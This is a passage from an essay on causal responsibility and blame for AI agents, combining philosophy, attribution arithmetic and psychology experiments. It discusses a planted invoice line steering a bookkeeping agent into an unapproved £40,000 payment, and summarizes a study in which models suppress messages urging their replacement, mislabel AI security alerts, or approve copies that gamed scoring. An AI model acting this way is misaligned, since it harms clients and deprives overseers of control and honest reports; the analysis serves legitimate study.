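Deery and Nahmias set out the idea of a causal source, which Gudmunsen later borrowed, in a 2017 reply to the manipulation argument. They rely on interventionism, roughly the view that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Almost any event has a great many causes in this sense. For Deery and Nahmias, the causal source is the one whose link to the outcome is the most "invariant". Tierney and Glick (2020), in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, quote their two conditions. The link between X and Y is more invariant than the link between W and Y if:

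1. with the background conditions held fixed, it predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the other link does under interventions on W; and
2. it predicts Y across a wider range of relevant changes in the background conditions.

Tierney and Glick call these conditions reliability and stability. A dimmer dial has a reliable link to the light if every position gives a different brightness, and the link is stable if the dial still works in a heatwave or a thunderstorm.

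Deery and Nahmias apply the definition to two men in a deterministic world. On a deserted street, Danny finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID, thinks for a while about returning it, and keeps the money. Manny lives exactly the same life, but Diana, the goddess who made Ernie, assembled the egg Manny grew from so that he would steal the money thirty years later.

Danny's decision is a good predictor of his theft. If he had decided to return the wallet, he would have returned it, and his decision to keep it would have led to the theft whatever the weather. Nothing in his distant past predicts the theft as well. Many small changes in the thirty years after his conception, for example, would have prevented it.

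Manny's decision predicts his theft exactly as well as Danny's decision predicts his own, but Diana's decision predicts Manny's theft better. If a police officer suddenly appeared, Danny would stop, whereas Diana would have foreseen the officer and arranged things differently. Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* retells another example, in which an exciting phone call from a sister would distract an ordinary thief from the wallet. Diana would foresee the call and get the man she manipulates to turn off his phone earlier in the day.

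Diana and Manny tie on reliability, so stability makes Diana the causal source. Deery and Nahmias think people can be fully responsible only for acts whose causal source is their own psychology. Danny can therefore be responsible for his theft even if determinism is true, but Manny cannot be fully responsible, and may not be responsible at all.

Few developers or customers resemble Diana. If the client had objected in time, the firm in B would not have tried to transfer the £40,000 anyway. The attacker in A is more like her, because he wanted the payment and could have sent a reworded invoice if the first one failed.

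### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick object that the most reliable cause and the most stable cause can be different. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening. The boss can decide little more than whether to hire an assassin and which one. The assassin can choose among many methods, days and times, and each choice predicts a different murder, so her decision is more reliably linked to the death.

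The boss's decision has the more stable link to the murder. An assassin who was killing for fun or for practice might stay at home if she caught a cold, but an assassin with orders would probably go anyway. If she failed, the boss could hire somebody else. Deery and Nahmias do not specify how to weigh one condition against the other, so their definition does not identify the source of the murder.

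They could accept that the murder has no causal source, but then neither the boss nor the assassin would be responsible for it, although either would have been if he had acted alone. They could instead count a cause as a source if it ranks highest on either condition. That makes both the boss and the assassin sources, which seems right, but it also makes Manny a source of his theft, because he ties with Diana on reliability, and so it removes the difference between Manny and Danny.

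Giving priority to stability causes trouble in other cases. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and both the distraction and the pothole were necessary for the crash. The pothole may predict the crash across a wider range of conditions than the distraction does, but nobody thinks this clears the driver. Saying that causes can be sources to different degrees doesn't help either. Manny's decision is linked to his theft exactly as Danny's is to his, so the two men would be sources to the same degree and equally responsible.

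A defender might count the boss's order as part of the assassin's psychology, as her reason for killing. Her decision would then be at least as stable as the boss's and more reliable, so she alone would be the source and the boss would not be responsible. Tierney and Glick also think that drawing the boundary this way is circular, or at least uninformative, if it uses a theory of responsibility to build the causal model that was meant to determine who is responsible.

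This applies to A. The more stable cause of the payment may be the attacker if the planted line is part of the agent's circumstances, or the agent if the line counts as its reason for paying. As with the test of responsiveness, an engineer has to decide how to classify the line before she starts measuring.

Nobody seems to have fixed the definition. Torek declines to settle the dispute, though he objects to speaking of "the" causal source because several causes may tie for strongest. He instead distinguishes manipulation from determinism by arguing that Diana's control does not depend on how her victim deliberates, since she could have used other motives to get the same theft.

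In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias set aside their 2017 argument and argue that Diana could not exist in a universe like ours, even a deterministic one. No signal travels faster than light, so when she makes the egg she cannot know about a message that aliens thirty light-years away are sending at that moment. The message could reach Earth shortly before the theft and keep Manny at home watching the news. They think that someone who altered an egg merely to see what would happen would not be manipulating anyone.

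That description fits a customer who fine-tunes a model and then finds out what it does. It fits a developer less well if she keeps testing and retraining the model until it behaves as she wants. Deery and Nahmias accept that a manipulator who stays to watch and correct might still get the result she wants. Such a developer may have a good deal of control over the model's everyday behavior, but much less over a transfer that happens once in a thousand tasks.

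Tierney and Glick think stability is still useful for deciding where to intervene. Filling the pothole may be the best way to prevent the next crash, whoever was to blame for this one.

### Dividing a harm rate among three causes

Suppose the firm in B wants to know how much of the agent's bad behaviour comes from the fine-tuning. It still has the original weights, so it can run the same bookkeeping tasks on both versions. In some runs it adds a leading input, such as a supplier's note urging immediate payment. In some it uses a pressured deployment, with instructions that warn of a month-end deadline. These invented figures give the share of runs in which the agent makes an unapproved payment:

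| Circumstances | Original weights | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 20% |
| Leading input | 3% | 45% |
| Pressured deployment | 4% | 40% |
| Both | 10% | 70% |

With all three causes present, the rate is 69 points higher than with none. Removing only the fine-tuning lowers it by 60 points, removing only the input by 30, and removing only the pressure by 25. These drops add up to 115 points because the causes amplify one another, so adding the drops counts their joint effect more than once. The drops therefore can't be used as each cause's share of the increase.

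The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, avoids this. You add the causes one at a time, record how much each raises the rate when it arrives, and average over every possible order:

| Order of adding | Fine-tuning | Input | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, input, deployment | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning, deployment, input | 19 | 30 | 20 |
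| Input, fine-tuning, deployment | 42 | 2 | 25 |
| Input, deployment, fine-tuning | 60 | 2 | 7 |
| Deployment, fine-tuning, input | 36 | 30 | 3 |
| Deployment, input, fine-tuning | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average** | **39.3** | **15.8** | **13.8** |

Each row adds up to 69, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. A cause that never changed the rate would get no share, and two causes with identical effects would get equal shares. Fine-tuning gets 57 per cent of the rise, the input 23 per cent and the deployment 20 per cent.

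Averaging over the possible orders is a choice, however, and the Shapley value gives no special weight to the order in which the causes actually occurred. In B, the training came first, then the firm's instructions, then the invoice. In that order, shown in the second row of the table, the input adds the most and the fine-tuning the least, so someone who thinks causes should be counted as they arrive would blame the supplier's note.

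The shares also depend on the scale used to measure the effects. A change from 1 to 3 per cent is only two points, but it triples the rate. Statisticians often use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Fine-tuning adds between 19 and 60 points to the rate of unapproved payments across the four circumstances, but it multiplies the odds by between 16 and 26, so its effect is fairly steady on that scale. If the firm computes Shapley values from the logarithms of the odds, fine-tuning still gets 57 per cent, but deployment moves slightly ahead of the input, with 22 per cent to 21. The firm should therefore not put much weight on the order of the two smaller causes.

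### What the firm counts as the system

All these calculations start from the original weights, which suits a developer who says that "the system" is the model she supplied. If the system is the model the firm was using, it includes the fine-tuning, and the starting point is 20 per cent.

The remaining rise, from 20 to 70 per cent, divides into 27.5 points for the input and 22.5 for the deployment. The firm's data are the same under both descriptions. Under the first, most of the harm came from outside the system, through its training. Under the second, the system made unapproved payments in a fifth of its tasks when nobody was leading or pressing it, and it was very easily led. The arithmetic gives no basis for choosing between the descriptions, and the choice strongly affects whether the 39.3 points count for or against the system.

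The developer's original training gets no share on either description because it was present in every run, but it may still have made a difference. The agent in D is an extreme case. If it skipped approval in 60 per cent of tasks under every condition the firm tried, there would be no rise to divide, and an engineer could point only to the model.

### Twelve factors and 23 models

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment of this kind at AISI. They studied what makes models take "unsanctioned" actions, roughly those a model takes on its own and people would disapprove of. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values are the cause, which was one of several explanations they wanted to leave open.

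They built 11 environments, some of them variations on the same story. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could classify a security alert about AI as spam. In a third, a model reviewing transcripts from copies of itself could recommend deployment despite signs that the copies had exploited flaws in how their tasks were scored. Other language models judged whether the model had taken the action, using a written description of what to look for.

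Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of these environments. They called six of them strategic, because they affect whether an unsanctioned action would serve the model's ends:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal
- whether its goals or values conflict with those of the people around it
- whether somebody threatens to replace or restrict it
- whether people will review what it does
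- whether the action would achieve its purpose
- whether the model's reasoning is said to be private

The other six were instructions against misbehaving, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label the model had to put on its reasoning.

They set each feature at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The models came from four companies and ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of an unsanctioned action is the sum of a starting value for the model and environment and a contribution from each of the 12 features. The analysis was Bayesian, with a prior that assumed very little, and gave a range of plausible values for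 each contribution. Because the contributions are only added together, the regression would not pick out effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a threat that matters only when the model thinks its reasoning is private.

The four features with the largest effects were giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or not to. When goals and conflicts had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour 92 per cent of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating consequences, although Järviniemi and colleagues had made that feature less obvious than the threats and conflicts.

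To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much better the regression predicted the models' behaviour with the strategic features alone (A), the others alone (B), and all 12 (C). The strategic share is (A − B + C) / 2C, which is the earlier Shapley calculation with two groups instead of three causes. The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression explained, and for most models the share was between 30 and 70 per cent. There was too little evidence to estimate the share for six of the 23 models. More capable models were not clearly more strategic, though they tended to be more sensitive to conflicts over goals.

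One of those conflicts shows why a large effect doesn't necessarily indicate bad values. A user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counted as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. A human assistant who asked first might annoy her employer, but she would hardly have done something that needs an excuse.

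The results have other limits. In early versions of the environments the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers altered the environments until some models did, which risks circularity. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, they may stop at a version where misbehaviour is unusually high. Misbehaviour will then probably fall when they remove the threat, even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their changes on randomly chosen settings and models. They accept that the results may still not carry over to ordinary use, especially since some models noticed that they were in a test. They also find it unclear whether a strategic share of one half is high or low.

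The most important limit for the question of responsibility is that all 12 features are part of the model's instructions and surroundings. The regression gives each model its own starting value in each environment, so the comparison excludes whatever training contributed to that value. xAI's experiments on Grok's instructions have the same limit. If a conflict over goals doubles the odds that a model will hide a message, someone can correctly describe that as an effect of the conflict or as a fact about how the model handles conflicts.

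### What caused one payment

Rates describe many runs, but the client wants to know about the one payment that took her £40,000. Suppose the fine-tuned weights, the leading input and the pressured deployment were all in place when it was made. It would be a mistake to say that the fine-tuning was 57 per cent of the cause, or that there is a 57 per cent chance that it was the cause.

The firm's table does support a weaker conclusion. In 100 such runs there would be about 70 unapproved payments, compared with about 10 with the original weights. So at least 60 of the 70, or 86 per cent, would not have happened without the fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, at least 43 per cent depended on the input and at least 36 per cent on the pressure. These minimums add up to more than 100 per cent, so some of the payments must have depended on more than one cause. The table cannot show whether this payment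 was one of them.

To find out, the firm would have to replay the recorded session with the same random draws and one cause removed. It could describe the result using a measure from *Responsibility and Blame*, in which Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility for an event as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

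Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr B wins by 6 votes to 5, each of his supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has degree 1/6. Halpern's later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), adds a case in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support Mr B. The first could have changed the result alone, so he has degree 1. The second has degree 1/2, because his three votes would have decided the result if the first voter had split his eight evenly.

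Suppose the replays show that with its original weights, the agent would not have paid, and that the fine-tuned agent would have paid given either the leading input or the pressure, but not without at least one of them. Fine-tuning then has degree 1. The input has degree 1/2 because the payment depends on it only if the firm also removes the pressure, and the pressure has degree 1/2 for the same reason. The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole.

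Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, based on what the actor knew. An actor's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations it thought possible. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. If the firm in B thought there was a one in twenty chance that training for speed would make the agent's payments unsafe, its degree of blame might be about 1/20. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer could argue for basing blame on what the firm should have known instead. The firm could have learned a lot from a few test runs.

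They do not claim that either number measures moral blame. Both leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. President Truman was partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it gives an odd result when two AI agents check each payment and both carelessly pass one that the client has not approved. If the firm's software requires both approvals, either agent could have stopped the payment alone, so each has degree 1. If the software requires only one, each has degree 1/2. Yet an agent whose approval was enough by itself to release the money seems, if anything, more responsible than one whose approval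 was not.

The measure makes more sense as a guide to design. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to find systems in which too much depends on one part. When both agents correctly reject a payment under the rule requiring two approvals, each has degree 1/2 for the good result, because either rejection was enough to stop the payment. Under the rule requiring only one approval, each has degree 1, and one mistaken approval would lose the client's money.

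### Tracing the cause further back

If the firm establishes that the fine-tuning mattered, it may also want to know which training examples contributed to the output. The direct method is to leave out one example, repeat the training and see whether the agent changes. Testing each of 5,000 examples this way would mean training the model 5,000 times.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate each training example's effect on the output without retraining the model. An engineer calculates how small changes in the weights would affect the probability of the payment command, and how each training example changed the weights. She then adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. An example has a large influence if it moved the weights in a direction that made the payment more likely. The estimate is most reliable for small changes to the training data,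 and large neural networks do not fully satisfy its assumptions.

Even better estimates of each example's effect can mislead when the examples are redundant. Suppose 400 of the examples reward skipping approval, and any 100 of them would have been enough to teach the habit. Leaving out any one changes nothing, so the engineer might conclude that none of them mattered. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each example a degree of responsibility of 1/301, because 300 others would have to be removed before that example made a difference. The engineer would learn more by removing or altering whole groups of examples, as Betley and colleagues did when they presented insecure code as educational.

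Similar problems arise when several agents share a task. Suppose one agent summarises invoices, another checks for approval, and a third pays. The first mistakes a planted line for the client's approval and writes "approved" in its summary. The second trusts the summary without looking at the client's file, and the third pays. The firm can correct one agent's output and let the others continue. Either a correct summary or a proper check would have prevented the payment, so both mistakes were decisive.

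An engineer who has to name one failing agent could choose the one that made the earliest decisive mistake, in the summary, or the one that made the last, in the check. Finding the earliest mistake shows where things began to go wrong. But the second agent's only job was to check for approval, so the firm might reasonably think its failure was worse. That judgment depends on what the firm could expect of each agent, which the replays do not measure.

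## How causal explanations change people's blame

Clients, jurors and newspaper readers decide whom to blame without seeing replays, and what they hear about the cause can affect their decision. Psychologists have studied these effects for human wrongdoers and, more recently, for AI. Their experiments measure how much people assign blame, not how much they should. Even if everyone excused the bookkeeping agent in A after learning about the planted text, the excuse could still be a bad one. An experiment can test Greene and Cohen's prediction that vivid scientific explanations will weaken people's support for punishment, but it cannot show what wrongdoers deserve.

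### Chemical imbalances and abusive parents

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents questionnaires containing stories about someone's bad behaviour. Each story included a fact that helped to explain the behaviour, either a physiological one, such as a chemical imbalance, or an experience, such as having abusive parents. The stories also varied in how uniformly people with that background behave badly, and in whether the threat of a penalty deters them.

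Physiological explanations excused people more than experiential ones did. Uniformity and deterrence had smaller effects. Schwartz and Monterosso's newspaper article about the study, *Did Your Brain Make You Do It?*, reports that even a brain characteristic with a weak link to violence excused people more than a psychological factor with a strong link. Participants who read about the brain were more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to think character was involved.

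Schwartz and Monterosso use the term "naïve dualism" for the belief that either intentions or physical laws produce an act, and that people are responsible only when intentions do. They think this belief is mistaken because every intention is also a brain state. They would instead ask how strong the link is between cause and behaviour. If 1 per cent of people with a brain malfunction become violent, ordinary blame still seems to apply, but if 99 per cent do, one might start to doubt that it does.

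A strong link between a cause and an act does not by itself excuse the act. Hunger reliably leads people to eat, but it did not make Morse's writer any less responsible for eating. The agent in D skips approval in almost all its tasks, which makes its record worse. A strong link matters when it is evidence that the person could not have responded to reasons against the act.

The result on deterrence is odd on this view. Someone who would stop if she faced a penalty can react to at least one reason, so Fischer and Ravizza would expect deterrence to matter whatever the explanation. But deterrence had a significant effect only when the explanation was physiological. Perhaps participants already assumed that a person with abusive parents could respond to a threat, so they learned nothing new from the information.

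### Whether people think reasons were bypassed

Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues suspected that people excuse an agent when they think a cause has bypassed her reasons. In a 2007 study, Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran asked participants to read about deterministic worlds. Some read that people's thoughts, desires and plans caused their decisions, while others read that chemical reactions and neural processes did. The first group was more willing to hold the people in those worlds responsible. Determinism alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups read about deterministic worlds.

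Nahmias and Dylan Murray later asked participants directly whether people's desires affect what they do in a deterministic world. Participants who said that nobody in that world was responsible also tended to say that desires have no effect there. If they were confusing determinism with this bypassing of desires, their answers are poor evidence that ordinary people think someone is excused whenever their action has a cause. But David Rose and Shaun Nichols reanalysed the question and found a better fit with the reverse order, in which people first judge that nobody is responsible and this leads them to say that desires make no difference.

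Shariff and colleagues gave people general information about how the brain produces behaviour. These people then recommended shorter sentences in mock trials, according to *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (Allen, Vold and colleagues, 2019). A New Hampshire Public Radio article (2014) raises the same doubt about whether determinism or mechanism had this effect. If determinism was responsible, according to the article, neuroscience that isn't deterministic should have a different effect.

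People may also care whether the mechanism was working properly. In experiments reported in *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, participants thought that a brain-based explanation supported a moral, religious or scientific belief if the mechanism was functioning normally, but not if it was functioning abnormally. How common the mechanism was did not account for this difference. These judgments were about beliefs, and blame may work differently. If blame works the same way, people would excuse the bookkeeping agent very little when an engineer traced its output to ordinary processing, but much more when the cause was described as a malfunction.

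### Judges, jurors and the double-edged sword

*Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment, published by Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery in 2012, in which 181 American trial judges sentenced an imaginary man for aggravated battery. All of them read a psychiatrist's testimony that he was a psychopath, which the defence presented to some judges and the prosecution to others. Some judges in each group also read that his psychopathy was related to a low-activity version of MAOA, a gene that affects how the body breaks down several of the brain's chemical messengers.

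The judges regarded the psychopathy as a reason for a heavier sentence. But those who read the genetic explanation gave an average sentence of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 for the others. Lawyers call such evidence a double-edged sword because it can make a defendant seem both less to blame and more dangerous.

Critics pointed out that every judge had read about the psychopathy, so the study had no comparison group to show how much that information added to the sentence. The instructions also stated that treatment does not help adult psychopaths, which gave the judges a reason to worry about the danger the offender posed. The effect of the genetic explanation was small, about 8 per cent of the sentence.

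When other researchers repeated the experiment with German judges, the genetic evidence led the judges to rate the man less legally responsible but did not change their average sentence. The American judges had done almost the reverse, shortening the sentence without rating him less responsible. When the prosecution presented the genetic evidence, 23 per cent of the German judges also committed him to a psychiatric hospital, compared with 6 per cent without it.

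Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues gave 317 German law students a manslaughter case that either attributed the defendant's psychopathy to a brain injury or the MAOA gene, or gave no biological explanation for it. The students thought him more legally responsible when they had no biological explanation, but the explanations did not significantly change the length of the sentence or the kind of custody they chose. The researchers conclude that the effect of biological evidence depends heavily on a country's legal system.

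Allen and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had missed two opposing effects of causal explanations on sentencing because they asked only about prison. They recruited 330 American adults online and asked them to sentence a man who had sexually assaulted a neighbour. Participants could impose up to four years in prison, up to four years of compulsory hospital treatment afterwards, or both. Some read that the man had a tumour in a part of the brain that controls impulses, some that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse-control disorder, and some that he was healthy. The average prison sentence was 0.95 years for the man with the tumour, 1.65 for the man with the psychological disorder and 2.49 for the healthy man. Participants also gave the man with the tumour longer periods in hospital than the man with the psychological diagnosis.

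Participants seemed to want the man in hospital because of what they thought he deserved, and perhaps because of a duty to give him medical care. Fear of him explained the results less well. The comparison has a weakness, because a tumour is something that happened to the man, while "impulse-control disorder" sounds like a description of what he is like. Participants may have excused him because the cause was foreign to him rather than because it was biological.

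Many experiments have found no effect. Allen and colleagues cite one team that combined the results of its four experiments on brain evidence and found no influence on guilty verdicts. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues describe an American study of jurors in which evidence of a genetic tendency to impulsive violence affected neither the conviction nor the sentence, while evidence of childhood abuse made sentences longer. The longer sentences conflict with Kaye's view that such abuse should count in the defendant's favour.

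Courts sometimes accept biological explanations. *Ethical issues in the use of genetic predictions of aggressive behavior* reports that an Italian court reduced a man's sentence in 2009 because of his genetic predisposition to violence. A legal scholar who analysed hundreds of American cases involving biological evidence calls it a myth that such evidence is a double-edged sword, able to hurt defendants as well as help them. Greene and Cohen's prediction has only modest support so far. Biological explanations sometimes reduce blame or punishment, but in much of the research the effect is small or absent, and it depends on the question asked.

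### Explainable systems

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) report three experiments with a total of 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, an AI system rejected a woman for a programming job. It gave either no explanation, her lack of experience as the reason, or her being a woman as the reason. In the other two, a hospital's AI system told a patient with worrying symptoms to wait, and she either saw a doctor eight hours later or died. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved, from 0 to 6.

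In the third experiment, average blame for the system was 3.05 when it gave no explanation, 3.19 when it gave an acceptable one and 3.17 when it gave a discriminatory one. Differences at least this large would arise about 44 per cent of the time if explanations had no effect (F(2,523) = 0.82, p = .443). Average blame for the developer rose from 3.88 with no explanation to 4.88 with a discriminatory one. In the second experiment, participants blamed the system slightly more for a discriminatory explanation than for an acceptable one, but across all three experiments combined, the effect of discrimination on blame for the machine was close to zero.

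Lima and colleagues also tried to find out whether people blame a system more when it seems autonomous. In the third experiment, they told some participants that the system had learned from past decisions without explicit rules from its developers, and told the rest nothing about this. They then asked how far the developer had controlled or programmed the decision. The statement accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the answers. They call this effect not significant although they report p < .05, but in an appendix they say, more plausibly, that it was too weak. The statement did not significantly change blame, but because it had hardly changed what people believed about the system, this result does not show that autonomy is irrelevant to blame.

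Many participants explained their ratings by writing that people had made the system or that it was only following its programming. They tended to blame it about a point less than others did, and their reasoning is close to the causal theory of excuse. Participants who objected to the idea of blaming a machine gave it almost no blame, while those who accepted the idea blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans.

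Lima and colleagues conclude that this attitude matters most. Their statistical model explained about 44 per cent of the variation in blame for the machine when it included people's stated reasons, but only about 3 per cent without them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote the reasons to justify the ratings the model was predicting. Someone who has just rated the machine 6 out of 6 for blame is likely to write that it was to blame.

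People sometimes worry that developers use machines to deflect blame. The results here are reassuring, because participants who stressed the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more than others did.

We can't infer from this how people would react to the planted text in A. An explainable system gives reasons for its decisions whether or not anything has gone wrong, and a reason like "You lack the necessary experience" is meant to justify the rejection. A developer who says that an attacker hid a line in the invoice is explaining a failure after the fact, not justifying the payment. Her explanation could lower blame for the agent even if the reasons that systems routinely give do not.

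### Who chose to hack the bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what set off the harmful act in stories about hackers who take millions from a bank and its customers. People in Britain and the United States rated the causal role and blame of everyone involved from 0 to 100, as well as how far each could have foreseen the result.

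The simplest version involved a user called Henry Brown, who asked an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided by itself to hack the bank. A later experiment added a version in which Brown ordered the hacking, and another in which the system wanted money to gain power after Brown had merely mentioned his political plans. The next experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The average ratings of blame were:

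| Version | AI | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, Brown does it | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, Brown chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

The AI broke into the accounts in each of the first three versions, but people blamed it 27 points less when Brown had told it to. An order from a user is a causal explanation of what the AI did, so this is some evidence that such explanations reduce people's blame for a machine. The order did not remove the blame, which was still 47, well above zero. Giving the AI its own goal as well as a choice of means made no significant difference.

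An order excused Brown much less. He received 87 points when he hacked the bank on the AI's orders and 94 when hacking was his own idea. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people think a human can refuse an order and an AI cannot. But both of Brown's ratings were near the maximum, which left little room for a larger difference. The source of the orders also differed. Brown took his from an AI, and people might excuse him more for obeying an employer.

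Blaming the AI less is also hard to justify if it could have recognised the theft and refused, as the human bookkeeper with the dishonest colleague could. Participants who assumed that the AI could only obey had a better reason for leniency, but that limitation was not stated in the story.

### Adding a developer or dividing the system

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment introduced the company that had developed the AI. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to run proper safety tests, and Brown had left the system unsupervised while he went out for groceries. Compared with the earlier experiment without a developer, Brown's causal rating fell from 51 to 38 and his blame rating from 50 to 36. The AI's causal rating fell from 80 to 73 and its blame rating from 74 to 68, but neither change was significant. The developer was rated 82 for both causal role and blame.

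When another human was added, ratings of the humans and of the AI both fell, and the two drops did not differ significantly. These results do not quite establish Carro and Lagnado's inference that adding another human affects how people judge the humans but not how they judge the AI. When Brown had ordered the hacking, adding a developer did not significantly change anyone's causal role or blame. The developer was also negligent in both versions, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people merely learn that a system has a developer.

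Participants rated the developer's causal role in the hacking about as highly as the AI's, even though the developer was far from the hacking in the chain of events and did not intend it. This result counts against the fear that nobody will blame humans for what an autonomous system does.

In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the hacking, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame and the language model 70, with a similar gap in their causal ratings. When he had ordered the hacking, participants gave the two parts almost the same ratings.

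People blamed the tool more, even though the language model worked out how to rob the bank. This may have been because people often give more weight to whoever acts last, and because the story described the tool as acting "autonomously". The result might benefit a company that sells only the language model.

Dividing the AI system into two parts lowered Brown's causal rating from 51 to 25, although his role in the story was the same. Carro and Lagnado also report that the AI's causal rating fell from 80 to 69. They say they averaged the ratings for the two parts, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone. The average would be about 74, so the fall for the whole system is probably smaller than reported.

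### Testing the explanation of one failure

A direct test would keep the harm and the agent the same and change only what people learn about the cause. Participants could read about the £40,000 transfer and rate how much they blame the agent, its developer and the firm. They could then read one of five continuations and rate everyone again, as Allen and colleagues' participants did with the prison sentence:

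- investigators are still looking for the cause
- an attacker planted a line in the invoice
- the firm had trained the agent to value speed over checking
- the agent's instructions said the money was not real
- the agent was working normally, with an equally detailed account of how the network produced the payment

The last continuation matters most for the causal theory because it describes a cause in as much detail as the others but mentions nothing unusual. If it reduced blame as much as the planted line, people would be treating any explanation of a machine as an excuse. If only the other explanations reduced blame, people would be distinguishing between causes, although they might still be wrong about which ones excuse the machine.

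Experimenters should also ask participants whether the client's refusal could have stopped the agent. If those who answer no are the ones who excuse the agent, that would fit Nahmias's view. To address Rose and Nichols's objection, the experimenters would have to vary this fact themselves, by telling participants either that the agent stopped in repeat runs when the client objected or that it paid anyway.

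Other participants could read the same stories with a human bookkeeper in place of the agent, a forged note in place of the planted text, and a manager's training in place of the fine-tuning. It would help to ask everyone beforehand whether a machine can ever be to blame, because people who think it cannot may give the agent 0 both times, and their answers would not show whether a causal explanation excuses it.

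Such an experiment would need many participants. Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 67 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in a similar comparison would take roughly 400 people in each group. Asking each person twice would reduce this number, but might make the purpose of the experiment obvious.

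A study could attribute the explanation to the developer for half the participants and to an independent investigator for the rest. People may give less weight to an excuse from the company that sells the model, and xAI itself attributed Grok's posts to old instructions.
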